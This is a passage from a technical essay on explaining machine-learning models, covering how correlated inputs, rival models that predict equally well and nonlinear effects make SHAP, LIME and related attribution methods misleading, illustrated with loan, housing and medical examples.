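The other experiment used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 genes' activity plus noise. They fitted a LASSO and ranked the genes by marginal and by conditional values. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because the LASSO tends to select one gene from a correlated group and conditional values spread the credit over the whole group. An elastic net, which adds a penalty on squared coefficients, spreads the weight over correlated genes, so marginal values for that model also spread the credit. An analyst may therefore get much of the benefit by switching to an elastic net and keeping marginal values, which are simpler.

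Calling conditional Shapley values "true to the data" is also generous. In the two-input example, suppose again that the outcome equals $x_1$. A one-unit rise in $x_2$ goes with a rise of 0.8 in the average outcome overall, but with no change among people with the same $x_1$. A researcher might want either number. The conditional Shapley value is 0.4, the average of the two, because it gives equal weight to the two orders in which an observer might learn the inputs.

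Conditional values can help detect proxies. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 Americans from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it received credit even though the model did not use it, because it was correlated with the inputs the model did use. A lender could look for indirect reliance on a protected characteristic in the same way, although Chen and colleagues note that simpler correlation checks would also work.

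The same property makes the attributions depend on which inputs the analyst decides to list. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding an exact copy of an input. Applied to the loan model with high debt and unemployment, their formulas give the following for the borrower with both, whose predicted risk is 30 percentage points above average:

| Inputs listed | Debt | Copy of debt | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
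| Debt and unemployment | 17.5 | – | 12.5 |
| Debt, its copy and unemployment | 8.3 | 8.3 | 13.3 |

No prediction has changed, but unemployment now ranks first. Marginal values would stay at 17.5, 0 and 12.5 if the model used only the original debt record.

### Models that predict equally well

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still be a poor guide to the data, because refitting would have produced a different model. The ten LASSO models of house values, for example, disagreed about which variables to keep. If two debt records $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical, the LASSO's penalty is the same for using either one or any weighted average of the two, so neither the data nor the penalty determines which record the model should use.

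Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about rankings of inputs. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts input $j$ above input $k$ whenever the model's attribution to $j$ is larger.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model under consideration.
- It has no ties if it puts one input above the other in every pair.

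The theorem is that no ranking can have all three properties if, for some pair of inputs, one model attributes more to $j$ and another attributes more to $k$. To prove this, suppose the ranking puts $j$ above $k$. It must put one above the other because it has no ties. Since the ranking is stable, it also puts $j$ above $k$ for the model that attributes more to $k$, so it isn't faithful to that model. The same argument works with $j$ and $k$ exchanged.

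Caraker and colleagues verified the theorem in the proof checker Lean, so it is correct. It also follows almost immediately from the definitions. "Stable" means that one list must match all the models, and no list can match two models that disagree. The proof doesn't involve accuracy or correlation. Whether the theorem matters in practice depends on whether models that predict equally well disagree.

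Caraker and colleagues argue that when two inputs play exactly the same role in the data-generating process, a fitting procedure with no built-in preference between them is as likely to produce a model that relies more on the first as one that relies more on the second. This is because swapping the two inputs throughout any model that relies more on the first gives a model that has the same expected error but relies more on the second.

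Two independent inputs with equal coefficients would also swap ranks from one sample to the next, so this argument holds even without correlation, although Caraker and colleagues list zero correlation as a way to avoid the problem. Correlation makes inputs with unequal effects hard to rank as well, as their simulations with boosted trees show. The table gives how often refitted models disagreed about the order of two inputs, by the correlation between them and the difference between their true coefficients.

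| Correlation | No difference | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

The direction is believable, but the thresholds are imprecise. A second simulation in the same paper, also at a correlation of 0.9, found no disagreement once the coefficients were 1.1 and 0.9, where the first had found 48%.

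Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to see how common the problem is. For each dataset, they fitted 20 boosted-tree models that differed only in the random seed, ranked the inputs in each model by average absolute SHAP value, and looked at every pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5. They called a pair unstable if more than 10% of the models ranked its two inputs in the less common order, and a dataset unstable if it contained at least one such pair. They found that 52 datasets, or 68%, were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% among those with 20 or more.

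A dataset counts toward the 68% if it has just one unstable pair, even if it has hundreds of pairs and the unstable one is at the bottom of the ranking, where nobody would look. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models often miss a pair that is only slightly unstable. But a pair can also be wrongly counted as unstable, and the chance of at least one such error grows with the number of pairs. If models put a pair in the less common order 5% of the time, there is a 7.5% chance that at least three of the 20 will do so, which is enough for the pair to count. With 30 such pairs, the chance that at least one would count is about 90% if the pairs were independent. So the survey shows that most of these datasets probably contain some pair that a single model can't rank reliably, but not that 68% of SHAP rankings are useless.

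Some correlated pairs were much less stable than others. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance changed in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed order in only 2%. In a dataset of 32,581 real loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable.

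American law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, so unstable explanations can affect people directly. Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender whose inputs included five correlated sources of income, such as salary and bonus, and fitted 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants the lender rejected, 43% would have received a different main reason depending on which model the lender used.

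### The Bank of England simulation

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino tested four explanation methods on two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The inputs were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.2 and some much stronger pairs. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network to each dataset, then ranked the inputs with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance. They compared each ranking with the order of the true coefficients and repeated the exercise 500 times.

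With independent inputs, the rankings agreed almost perfectly. With correlated inputs, the median rank correlation for the ten most important inputs typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative values. In many runs, one of the three most important inputs dropped far down the list or out of the top ten.

This is a serious warning for anyone who uses one SHAP chart to learn what drives an outcome. Cickovic and Serafino go further and conclude that the methods obscure what drives the model's behaviour. Their design can't support that conclusion, because it compares the explanations with the process that generated the data, not with the fitted model. If a forest relied on a proxy instead of the input with the large true coefficient, a faithful explanation would rank the proxy first, and they would count that as a failure of the explanation.

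Most of the ranking errors must come from differences between the fitted models and the true formula. Because that formula is linear, applying permutation importance, partial dependence or marginal SHAP to it would have recovered the order of the coefficients despite the correlations, provided all the inputs had the same variance. The fitted models could differ from the formula on realistic cases by giving weight to the wrong member of a correlated group, a model error that an explanation ought to reveal. They could also differ only on impossible cases, which a better explanation method would avoid using. The simulation doesn't show how much each kind of difference contributed.

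The linear regression offers a partial check. With 50,000 rows and inputs of equal variance, the standard error of a coefficient is only about one seventieth of the noise's standard deviation, even for an input whose variance is 90% predictable from the others. The regression should recover the coefficients almost exactly, so the explanations should rank the inputs correctly. If the regression's rankings deteriorated as much as the forest's, the likely cause would be noise or the scaling of the inputs. If only the flexible models' rankings deteriorated, the cause would be their errors or their behaviour away from the data. Cickovic and Serafino don't distinguish between these possibilities.

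They also say that even mild correlation causes the problem, citing the average correlation of about 0.2. But the 50 inputs form 1,225 pairs, and the strongly correlated pairs may cause most of it. A simulation in which every pair had a correlation of 0.2 would show whether mild correlation is enough.

### What the remedies cost

The two models of the duplicated debt record show which problem each remedy addresses. The table gives results for the borrower with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, listing the application's record first and the bureau's second.

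| Method | $x_1$ | $6x_1 - 5x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | 1, 0 | 6, −5 |
| Slopes of accumulated local effects | 1, 0 | 6, −5 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley value of the two records as one input | 1 | 1 |

**Accumulated local effects** replace the partial dependence plot. The curve for input $j$ is

$$\text{ALE}_j(x) = \int_{x_{\min}}^{x} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\Big|\, x_j = t\right] dt.$$

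At each value $t$, the method averages the input's partial effect among people who have about that value, then adds up these averages from the lowest value to $x$. In practice, the analyst divides the input's range into intervals. For each person in an interval, the analyst runs the model with the input at the interval's upper end and again at its lower end, keeping the person's other inputs unchanged. The average difference between the two predictions is the curve's rise over that interval. Because each person's input changes only within their own interval, the model is never run with $200,000 of debt for someone who has $20,000.

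Averaging changes in predictions instead of their levels is essential. In the example with a correlation of 0.8 and the model $f(x) = x_1$, a plot of the average prediction among people with each value of $x_2$ would have a slope of 0.8, because people with a high $x_2$ tend to have a high $x_1$. The accumulated local effect of $x_2$ is correctly flat, because the model does not use $x_2$.

Accumulated local effects reduce extrapolation but don't eliminate it. Borgonovo and colleagues point out that the artificial cases stay within one interval's width of real ones, so narrower intervals keep them closer. But those intervals also contain fewer people, which makes the curve noisier. When two inputs are identical, even a tiny change to one of them produces an impossible case, which is why the curves for $6x_1 - 5x_2$ still have slopes of 6 and −5. The method also describes only the model at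 hand, so it doesn't show how near-equivalent models differ.

**Conditional Shapley values** give both debt models the same attributions, because they use a model's predictions only for realistic cases, and those predictions are identical. This is a real advantage over the marginal version. It shrinks once the inputs are less than perfectly correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, the model $x_1$ gives 0.6 and 0.4 while the model $x_2$ gives 0.4 and 0.6, so the gap is smaller but the ranking still reverses. Caraker and colleagues prove that conditional values can't escape the reversal when the two inputs have equal effects and symmetric roles. (Their experiments on this point used the "interventional" setting of the SHAP software, which computes the marginal version, so they don't test the conditional one.)

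Conditional SHAP is difficult in practice because it requires estimating how the absent inputs are distributed given every possible set of known ones. For linear models, Chen and colleagues reduce this to one computationally intensive calculation that can be reused for every case, but they assume the inputs are jointly normal. Cickovic and Serafino consider conditional SHAP impractical for routine use. If the estimated distributions are wrong, the attributions will contain errors that do not come from the model.

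For permutation importance, the analyst can similarly shuffle only the part of an input that the others don't predict, or refit the model without the input. Hooker and Mentch found that these alternatives rank inputs in much the same order as each other. The alternatives measure what an input adds to the rest, so correlated inputs lose importance. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the importance of $x_1$ falls from 2 to 0.72 under restricted shuffling. With two identical debt records, the lender could drop either one without losing accuracy, and an analyst who looked at them one at a time would conclude that debt doesn't matter. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked as important under standard shuffling but as minor after refitting, presumably because other inputs carry much of the same information.

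**Grouping** avoids this by treating the correlated inputs as one. If the analyst always keeps or replaces the two debt records together, no borrower has contradictory records, and debt gets an attribution of 1 in both models. Grouping also restores the 17.5 and 12.5 points in the loan example with the copied input. Vector SHAP groups the past values of a series in this way.

Group-level explanations don't show which member of a group matters. Sometimes an analyst needs to know that, for instance when a government must choose between reducing monthly payments and reducing debt. Members of a group can also have opposite effects that cancel in the total. Groups are easy to define only when correlations are very high or close to zero. When many correlations are moderate, an analyst has to choose a cutoff, and inputs in different groups will still be correlated. Cickovic and Serafino recommend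 explanations at group level but admit that defining the groups can become a research project.

Caraker and colleagues propose averaging over refitted models as a remedy. The analyst fits the model, say, 25 times, computes each input's average absolute SHAP value in every fit, and averages the results. If the difference between two inputs is small compared with how much it varies between fits, the analyst reports a tie. In their simulations, 25 fits reduced disagreements within correlated groups from 16–19% of comparisons to 3–4%.

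Close pairs of inputs need many more models. For the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, averaging 25 models reduced disagreements only from 45% to 30%. Caraker and colleagues report no disagreements with 50 models, but they had only 50 models in total, so every average used the same ones. Their formula suggests this pair would need about 120.

Changing the random seed may also miss much of the uncertainty. Boosting software that doesn't subsample the rows or columns produces the same model with every seed, so the ranking would look perfectly stable even if it were arbitrary. Refitting on resampled data is a better test. Averaging across fits doesn't remove errors that the fits share. It should help with neural networks, whose predictions away from the data scatter in different directions. Random forests tend to err in the same direction away from the data, so the average of 25 forests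 would still assign importance to an irrelevant input.

An average over 25 models also does not explain any one of them. A researcher who wants to know which inputs predict default may prefer the average, having no particular interest in the model that one seed produced. But a lender has to explain the model that rejected the applicant. If that model relied on income and another would have relied on the ratio of debt to income, ranking the two inputs equally describes the evidence well but misreports how the lender's model reached its decision.

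## What goes wrong when effects are nonlinear?

A faithful explanation can mislead even when all the inputs are independent. Independence ensures that the methods create only realistic cases and that marginal and conditional Shapley values agree. But if the model is curved or its inputs interact, an analyst who reads attributions as effects can still get the size and even the direction of an effect wrong.

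### A curve in one input

Take the model $f(x) = x^2$, where $x$ has a standard normal distribution (mean 0 and variance 1). The relationship is U-shaped, like the one Buckmann and Joseph found between business lending and unemployment. The average prediction is $\mathbb{E}[x^2] = 1$. Since there is only one input, SHAP attributes the whole difference from the average to it:

$$\phi(x) = x^2 - 1.$$

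The partial effect is the slope of the curve, $2x$.

| $x$ | Prediction | SHAP value | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | +3 | −4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| 2 | 4 | +3 | +4 |

At $x = 0.5$ the SHAP value is negative because the prediction is below average, but a small increase in $x$ would raise the prediction. At $x = -2$ the SHAP value is $+3$, but a small increase in $x$ would lower the prediction steeply. The cases at $x = -2$ and $x = 2$ have the same SHAP value and opposite slopes. The SHAP value and the slope have opposite signs whenever $x$ is below $-1$ or between $0$ and $1$, which holds for exactly half of the population.

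In a linear model, dividing the SHAP value by the input's distance from its mean gives the slope. Here it gives −1.5 at both 0.5 and −2, where the true slopes are +1 and −4. The sign in Joseph's share coefficient doesn't help either, because it comes from a linear regression, and the best-fitting straight line through this curve is flat.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, point out that a SHAP value doesn't depend on how the model behaves near the case. The formula uses only population averages and the prediction for the case itself, so an analyst who wants to know the effect of a small change needs the slope.

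### Effects that cancel in the average

Another example is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ with independent standard normal inputs. Here $x_1$ might be a change in interest rates and $x_2$ a household's net savings, both measured from their averages. A rate rise increases the predicted income of savers and reduces that of borrowers.

The partial dependence on $x_1$ at the value $v$ is $v \times \mathbb{E}[x_2] = 0$, so the plot is flat, and so is the plot for $x_2$. Accumulated local effects are flat too, because the partial effect of $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages zero. An economist who saw only these plots would conclude that interest rates don't matter, although they matter to almost every household.

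SHAP does register the effect. Knowing only one of the inputs leaves the expected prediction at zero, and knowing both moves it to $x_1 x_2$, so each input gets half of the product. If rates rise by 1 and a household has net savings of −2, the prediction is −2 and each input gets −1. But without the rate rise the prediction would be 2 higher, twice the amount SHAP attributes to it. Permutation importance also shows that both inputs matter. If the model is correct, shuffling either one raises the mean squared error by 2, which is twice the variance of the predictions. An input with high permutation importance and a flat partial dependence plot probably has effects that cancel.

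*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) demonstrates the same problem with a fitted model. They simulated 1,000 observations in which each one-unit increase in $x_2$ lowered the outcome by 5 when a third input was negative and raised it by 5 when that input was positive. Gradient boosting learned the pattern, but the partial dependence plot for $x_2$ was nearly flat.

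They remedy this by plotting a separate curve for each observation, which shows how the prediction changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed. The partial dependence curve is the average of these individual curves. In the simulation, some individual curves rose steeply and the others fell steeply. If the model has no interactions involving the input, the individual curves are parallel, so the plot can also be used to check for additivity.

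Goldstein and colleagues fitted a random forest to house prices in census tracts around Boston. On average, the predicted price hardly changed with the age of the houses. But the curves for individual tracts diverged once age passed about 60, by up to about 14% of the range of observed prices. The researchers coloured the curves by number of rooms and found that the predicted price tended to rise with age in tracts with larger houses and fall in tracts with smaller ones.

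Individual curves show that effects differ but not which other input is responsible, and with several interactions even coloured curves are hard to read. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) adds that the differences may reflect noise or overfitting. The curves would still describe the model correctly then, but an economist shouldn't take them as evidence that households differ.

### Plots for subgroups

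*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) automates the search for the responsible input. The method splits the data repeatedly, as a decision tree does, and chooses the splits that leave the individual effects within each group as similar as possible. The analyst then draws one plot per group. In data on bike rentals, for example, the effect of the hour of the day differs between working days and other days, but the average curve hides this difference.

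Subgroup plots work best when an input's effect changes only as another input crosses a threshold. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, one split on the third input completely separates the rising curves from the falling ones. In the product model, splitting households into savers and borrowers removes 64% of the variance in the slopes and gives average slopes of about +0.8 and −0.8. The rest of the variance remains because a household with large savings gains more from a rate rise than one with small savings. More splits would capture more of it, but would leave fewer households in each group and more plots to read.

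Herbinger and colleagues also describe the H-statistic, a single number that measures how much of the variance of the predictions remains after subtracting the partial dependence on one input and the joint partial dependence on all the others. It is 100% in the product model and 7% in the loan model with high debt and unemployment. There is no agreed threshold for calling an interaction strong.

### Separate terms for interactions

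SHAP has to divide every interaction among single inputs, because it has nowhere else to put it. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, give interactions their own terms. The analyst first chooses the largest number of inputs that a term may involve. If that number is two, the main effect of input $i$ is the change in the expected prediction when $i$ becomes known first, $v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$. The term for a pair starts from

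$$\delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S),$$

which is how much the two inputs add together beyond what each adds separately, when the inputs in $S$ are already known. The Shapley–Taylor term averages this over all orders of the $n$ inputs, with $S$ containing the inputs that come before both members of the pair:

$$I_{ij} = \frac{2}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{\delta_{ij}(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

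For the borrower with high debt and no job, the main effects are 15 points for debt and 10 for unemployment, which is what each adds when it becomes known first. The interaction is $60 - 45 - 40 + 30 = 5$ points, so the three terms add up to the same 30 points as before.

| Borrower | Debt | Unemployment | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt and unemployed | +15 | +10 | +5 | +30 |
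| High debt only | +15 | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| Unemployed only | −15 | +10 | −5 | −10 |
| Neither | −15 | −10 | +5 | −20 |

Borrowers with the same debt status now have the same main effect for debt. SHAP's 17.5 and 12.5 points for the first borrower are each a main effect plus half of the interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that, in general, SHAP gives each input its main effect, half of every two-way interaction it takes part in, a third of every three-way interaction, and so on. You therefore can't tell from one SHAP value whether the model used an input alone or in combination with others.

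A variable's main effect and its share of an interaction can also cancel. In the model $f = x_1 + x_1 x_2$, again with independent standard normal inputs, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is $x_1 + \tfrac12 x_1 x_2$. This value is zero for anyone with $x_2 = -2$, although each additional unit of $x_1$ lowers that person's prediction by 1. The Shapley–Taylor terms show the cancellation because they list the main effect, $x_1$, and the interaction, $-2x_1$, separately.

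Interaction terms still compare a case with an average. In the loan model, having both problems raises predicted risk by 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects ($60 - 30 - 20 + 10$). The table shows an interaction of 5 because half of the borrowers have each problem. The borrower with neither problem also gets an interaction of +5. If the analyst used that borrower as the baseline instead of the average, the terms for the borrower with both problems would be 20 and 10 for the separate effects and 20 for the interaction, which add up to the 50-point difference between the two borrowers.

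When an interaction involves more inputs than the index's terms allow, the index divides it among the largest terms available. For example, if the terms stop at pairs and the model adds $c$ only when three inputs are all present, each of the three pairs gets $c/3$ and the main effects don't change. An older measure, the Shapley interaction index, gives each pair $c/2$, so the pairs sum to $3c/2$, more than the $c$ the model adds.

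Calculating interactions takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, and 100 inputs form 4,950. As with SHAP, an exact calculation also needs the expected prediction for every subset of the inputs. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest sampling orders of the inputs, or using a less computationally demanding method to find a few influential inputs and calculating interactions only among those. Joseph suggests combining the inputs of little interest into one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists methods that detect interactions directly from a neural network's weights.

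Interactions among many variables are hard to estimate even when the computation is feasible. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions, which consist entirely of one interaction. With enough samples, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could detect a seven-way interaction, but estimating it precisely would have taken a prohibitive number of samples. With too few samples, the estimates included lower-order interactions that the function did not have.

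### The impossibility theorem

The problem with $x^2$ is general. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attribution for a single case may reveal nothing about how the model behaves near that case. The theorem applies to attribution methods that meet two conditions. The attributions must add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. The method must also be linear, meaning that when the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own curve. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that averages slopes along a path from a baseline to the case.

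The remaining assumptions are that the input is continuous, that some of the baseline data lie outside the neighbourhood of the case, and that the model comes from a class, such as neural networks, that can combine any behaviour near the case with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere.

Suppose a model predicts default risk from income alone. It gives an applicant a 20% risk, and the risk falls slightly as income rises from the applicant's level. If the average prediction over all incomes is 10%, income gets an attribution of +10 percentage points. If the average is 30%, it gets −10. A flexible model can have either average while making the same predictions near the applicant, because its predictions at other incomes can differ. A model in which risk rises with income near the applicant can also give income +10. Someone who sees only the +10 therefore cannot tell whether a slightly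 higher income would raise or lower the applicant's predicted risk.

Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a limit on decision rules. Suppose a rule uses the attribution to decide whether the prediction rises or falls with income. Take the rule's lowest success rate among models where the prediction rises, and its lowest success rate among models where it falls. Under their theorem, these two rates cannot sum to more than 1. Tossing a coin reaches that limit with a rate of one half in each case, and always answering "rises" reaches it with rates of 1 and 0, so in this sense the attribution is no better than random guessing.

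The theorem covers several practical tasks, including recourse (telling a rejected applicant whether to raise or lower an input to get a better prediction) and checking whether the model responds at all to an input that should have no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on estimated survival. That inference isn't valid in general. For small enough changes, the slope itself always gives the correct answer to such questions.

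The success rates are worst cases over all the models in the class, so the theorem doesn't show that SHAP is uninformative about the models people actually fit. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result for random models of the form $ax^n - x$. Under a condition on the input's distribution, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time, which is a high error rate but still better than random guessing.

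They also ran experiments with ten neural networks trained on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing at both tasks in almost every experiment. Slopes and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data.

These experiments show that a common way of reading SHAP values fails, but not that attributions are as uninformative about trained networks as they are in the theorem's worst case. In the recourse task, the rule predicted that raising an input would raise the output if the input's attribution exceeded some threshold. That rule would perform at about chance even on a linear regression, because the SHAP value has the opposite sign to the coefficient for people whose input is below average.

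### Asking the model directly

An analyst who can compute SHAP values can also change one input and rerun the model, which is simpler for many questions. This method doesn't average over other cases, and it works even when the model is nonlinear. The theorem doesn't apply because the analyst isn't relying on an attribution.

More general questions require more model runs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider whether a 5% change in an input can ever move the prediction by more than 1%, for a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs. By their formula, testing five random values of a single input detects such a response with 92% probability and never raises a false alarm. When ten inputs may change together, the same approach needs about 20,000 runs to exceed a 90% probability of detection. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so direct queries work best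 for narrow questions.

In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman argues that researchers should design and evaluate every explanation for a stated decision. She notes that a perfectly rational user who already had the inputs and knew how they relate to the outcome would gain nothing from attributions, because they add no information. Attributions can help only people who would otherwise fail to use the information they have, and whether attributions help them depends on the task.

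### Tests on models with known answers

*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) tests explanation methods on models whose correct explanations can be calculated. The models are 2,000 generated formulas with between 2 and 1,024 independent inputs. Each formula is a sum of terms, some of which are interactions of two or three inputs. When a term involves several inputs, the paper compares the term's value with the total attribution to those inputs, so a method isn't penalised for how it divides an interaction.

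SHAP came closest to the correct contributions, but every method got worse as the formulas gained inputs and interactions. Some of SHAP's error probably came from sampling, because Kernel SHAP can't evaluate every subset of so many inputs. SHAP could explain 91% of the formulas, partial dependence 82%, and LIME 39%. LIME failed on the more complicated formulas, which is the only reason its average error seemed to fall as inputs were added.

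Carmichael and Scheirer then fitted additive models and neural networks with known terms to real data. The table shows the cosine distance between the estimated and correct contributions, which is 0 when the two are proportional and 1 when they are unrelated.

| Data and model | Partial dependence | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, additive model | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices, neural network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.001 |
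| Reoffending, additive model | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| Reoffending, neural network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| Home-equity credit, additive model | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| Home-equity credit, neural network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.049 |

SHAP's advantage is real, but it comes partly from the test, which scores contributions to a prediction. SHAP estimates those contributions directly, while LIME estimates slopes. Carmichael and Scheirer convert LIME's slopes into contributions by multiplying them by the input's value. For $x^2$ at $x = 0.5$, the correct slope of 1 gives a contribution of 0.5, but the true contribution is 0.25. Partial dependence is also at a disadvantage because, in an additive model, its curves have the right shape but are each shifted by the average of all the other terms. Carmichael and Scheirer correct SHAP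 for a similar shift but describe no such correction for partial dependence, so its errors may be a poor measure of how well it recovers the shapes.

### Plotting many SHAP values

Defenders of SHAP can reply that economists seldom look at one attribution alone. They plot the SHAP values of many cases against the input, as Buckmann and Joseph did for unemployment. For $f(x) = x^2$, the points trace the curve $x^2 - 1$, the model's own curve moved down by 1. The reader can see that the prediction is rising at 0.5 and falling at −2. A threshold also appears as a jump in the points, whereas the slope would be zero everywhere except at the jump. Joseph stresses that the analyst doesn't have to specify the shape in advance, unlike someone who adds a squared term to a regression.

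The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to the plot because the plot combines attributions from many cases, including those on either side of the case of interest. It works exactly when the input doesn't interact with any other. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that marginal SHAP values then reproduce the model's curve, even if the inputs are correlated. When they fitted an additive model to commuting data and applied the standard Kernel SHAP software, the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

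When inputs interact, cases with the same value of an input get different SHAP values for it, so the points scatter vertically. If the inputs are independent, the average height of the points at each value is the partial dependence curve minus the average prediction. In the product model, the points fan out on both sides of a flat line, so the interaction is visible in the scatter but not in the partial dependence plot.

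Colouring the points by a second input can show which input is involved in the interaction, but it understates the size of the effect. In the loan model, the SHAP value of debt rises from −17.5 to +17.5 among the unemployed and from −12.5 to +12.5 among the employed. A reader would infer that high debt adds 35 points for the unemployed and 25 for the employed. Individual curves would show that it actually adds 40 and 20. The gap between the groups appears half its true size because SHAP credits half of the interaction to unemployment.

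How much this matters depends on the model. Bordt and von Luxburg compared several kinds of classifier on four small datasets and found that additive models without interactions were nearly as accurate as more complicated models. On the harder datasets, at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar past cases, relied heavily on interactions and tended to be less accurate than the additive model. An analyst who sees wide vertical scatter in a SHAP plot can therefore fit an additive model to the same data. If it predicts about as well as the original model, the interactions may not be worth explaining.

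## Does a faithful explanation of the model also describe the data?

An explanation may indicate that a model of loan default relies heavily on debt. A researcher can safely conclude from this that debt matters for default among real borrowers only if the explanation describes the model correctly and the model describes the borrowers correctly.

### What researchers do with SHAP and LIME

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang, Feng and Hu searched business research from 2018 to 2024 for SHAP or LIME. They found more than 700 matching papers and went through them until they had 150 that had used at least one of the methods to explain a model. Of these 150, 91% used SHAP and 14% used LIME.

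Of the 150 papers, 63 (42%) clearly drew conclusions about the data. Another 15% had ambiguous wording, and the rest interpreted only the model. The 63 papers mostly concluded that an input raises or lowers the outcome, that one input matters more than another, or that a few inputs matter most. One paper used SHAP values to infer what drives hotel guests' satisfaction, and advised managers to plan their services accordingly. Another recommended a machine-learning model with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

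Leading journals published 76% of the 63 papers that made these claims and 73% of the whole sample, so they did not filter the claims out. The 42% figure is only a rough estimate for the field, because Ragodos and colleagues don't report choosing the 150 papers at random, and classifying them required judgement. For example, they count as problematic a claim about the importance of inputs "in predicting" an outcome, which could be a claim about the model.

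### A simulated lender

To test whether such conclusions are safe, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applicants and a lender with a known rule. The ten inputs were age, sex, marital status, having a cosigner, income, credit score, length of credit history, recent credit inquiries, late payments and the share of available credit in use. The lender measures each input in standard deviations from its mean, multiplies it by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weights range from 5 for credit score and 3 for income down to 0.1 for being married and 0 for sex. The lender then adds a constant and some noise, and approves everyone whose total is at least zero. A neural network with 100 hidden units, trained on 80% of the applicants, classified 86% of the others correctly.

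The lender approved a loan for an applicant the paper calls John, who is 61 and married, earns about $66,000, and has a cosigner, a credit score of 761 and no late payments. SHAP gave its largest positive attribution to late payments and its largest negative one to being married. Someone who read these attributions as effects would conclude that late payments help an application and marriage hurts it. In the lender's rule, late payments hurt, marriage helps slightly, and the credit score matters most.

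Ragodos and colleagues then ran three tests on 100 applicants:

- The sign test measures how often an input's attribution has the same sign as its true effect.
- The ranking test measures the rank correlation between an applicant's ten attributions and the ten true effects. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no relationship.
- The top-inputs test takes the inputs with the largest attributions and measures how many of them are also among those with the largest true effects.

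LIME did better than SHAP on all three tests. SHAP did no better than random attributions on signs and rankings.

The results were similar on 100 more simulated datasets, which had between 3 and 100 independent inputs and a linear rule without noise. The models predicted 82% to 99% of test cases correctly. But with more than 20 inputs, SHAP generally matched the true sign less than half the time, and LIME about half the time.

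### How much of the failure is misreading?

The tests compare attributions with the effect of changing an input, but SHAP doesn't measure that effect. Even in a linear model, a SHAP value has the coefficient's sign only for people above the input's mean. Therefore, if Ragodos and colleagues had applied SHAP to the lender's true rule instead of the network, a perfect explanation would have scored about the same as random numbers.

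The ranking test may have the same flaw. The paper states that the top-inputs test uses magnitudes, but doesn't state this for the ranking test. If the rankings used signed values, a perfect SHAP explanation would again score about zero on average. Each applicant could have a counterpart who is equally far from the mean in the opposite direction on every input, and whose ranking would be exactly reversed.

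John's late payments are a clear case of misreading. He has none, while the average simulated applicant has 12, so his clean record should raise his predicted chance of approval, and the positive attribution is correct. His attribution for marriage should also be positive, because he is married and only half of the applicants are, but it isn't. That error comes from the network, or possibly from the estimation of the SHAP values, not from the reader.

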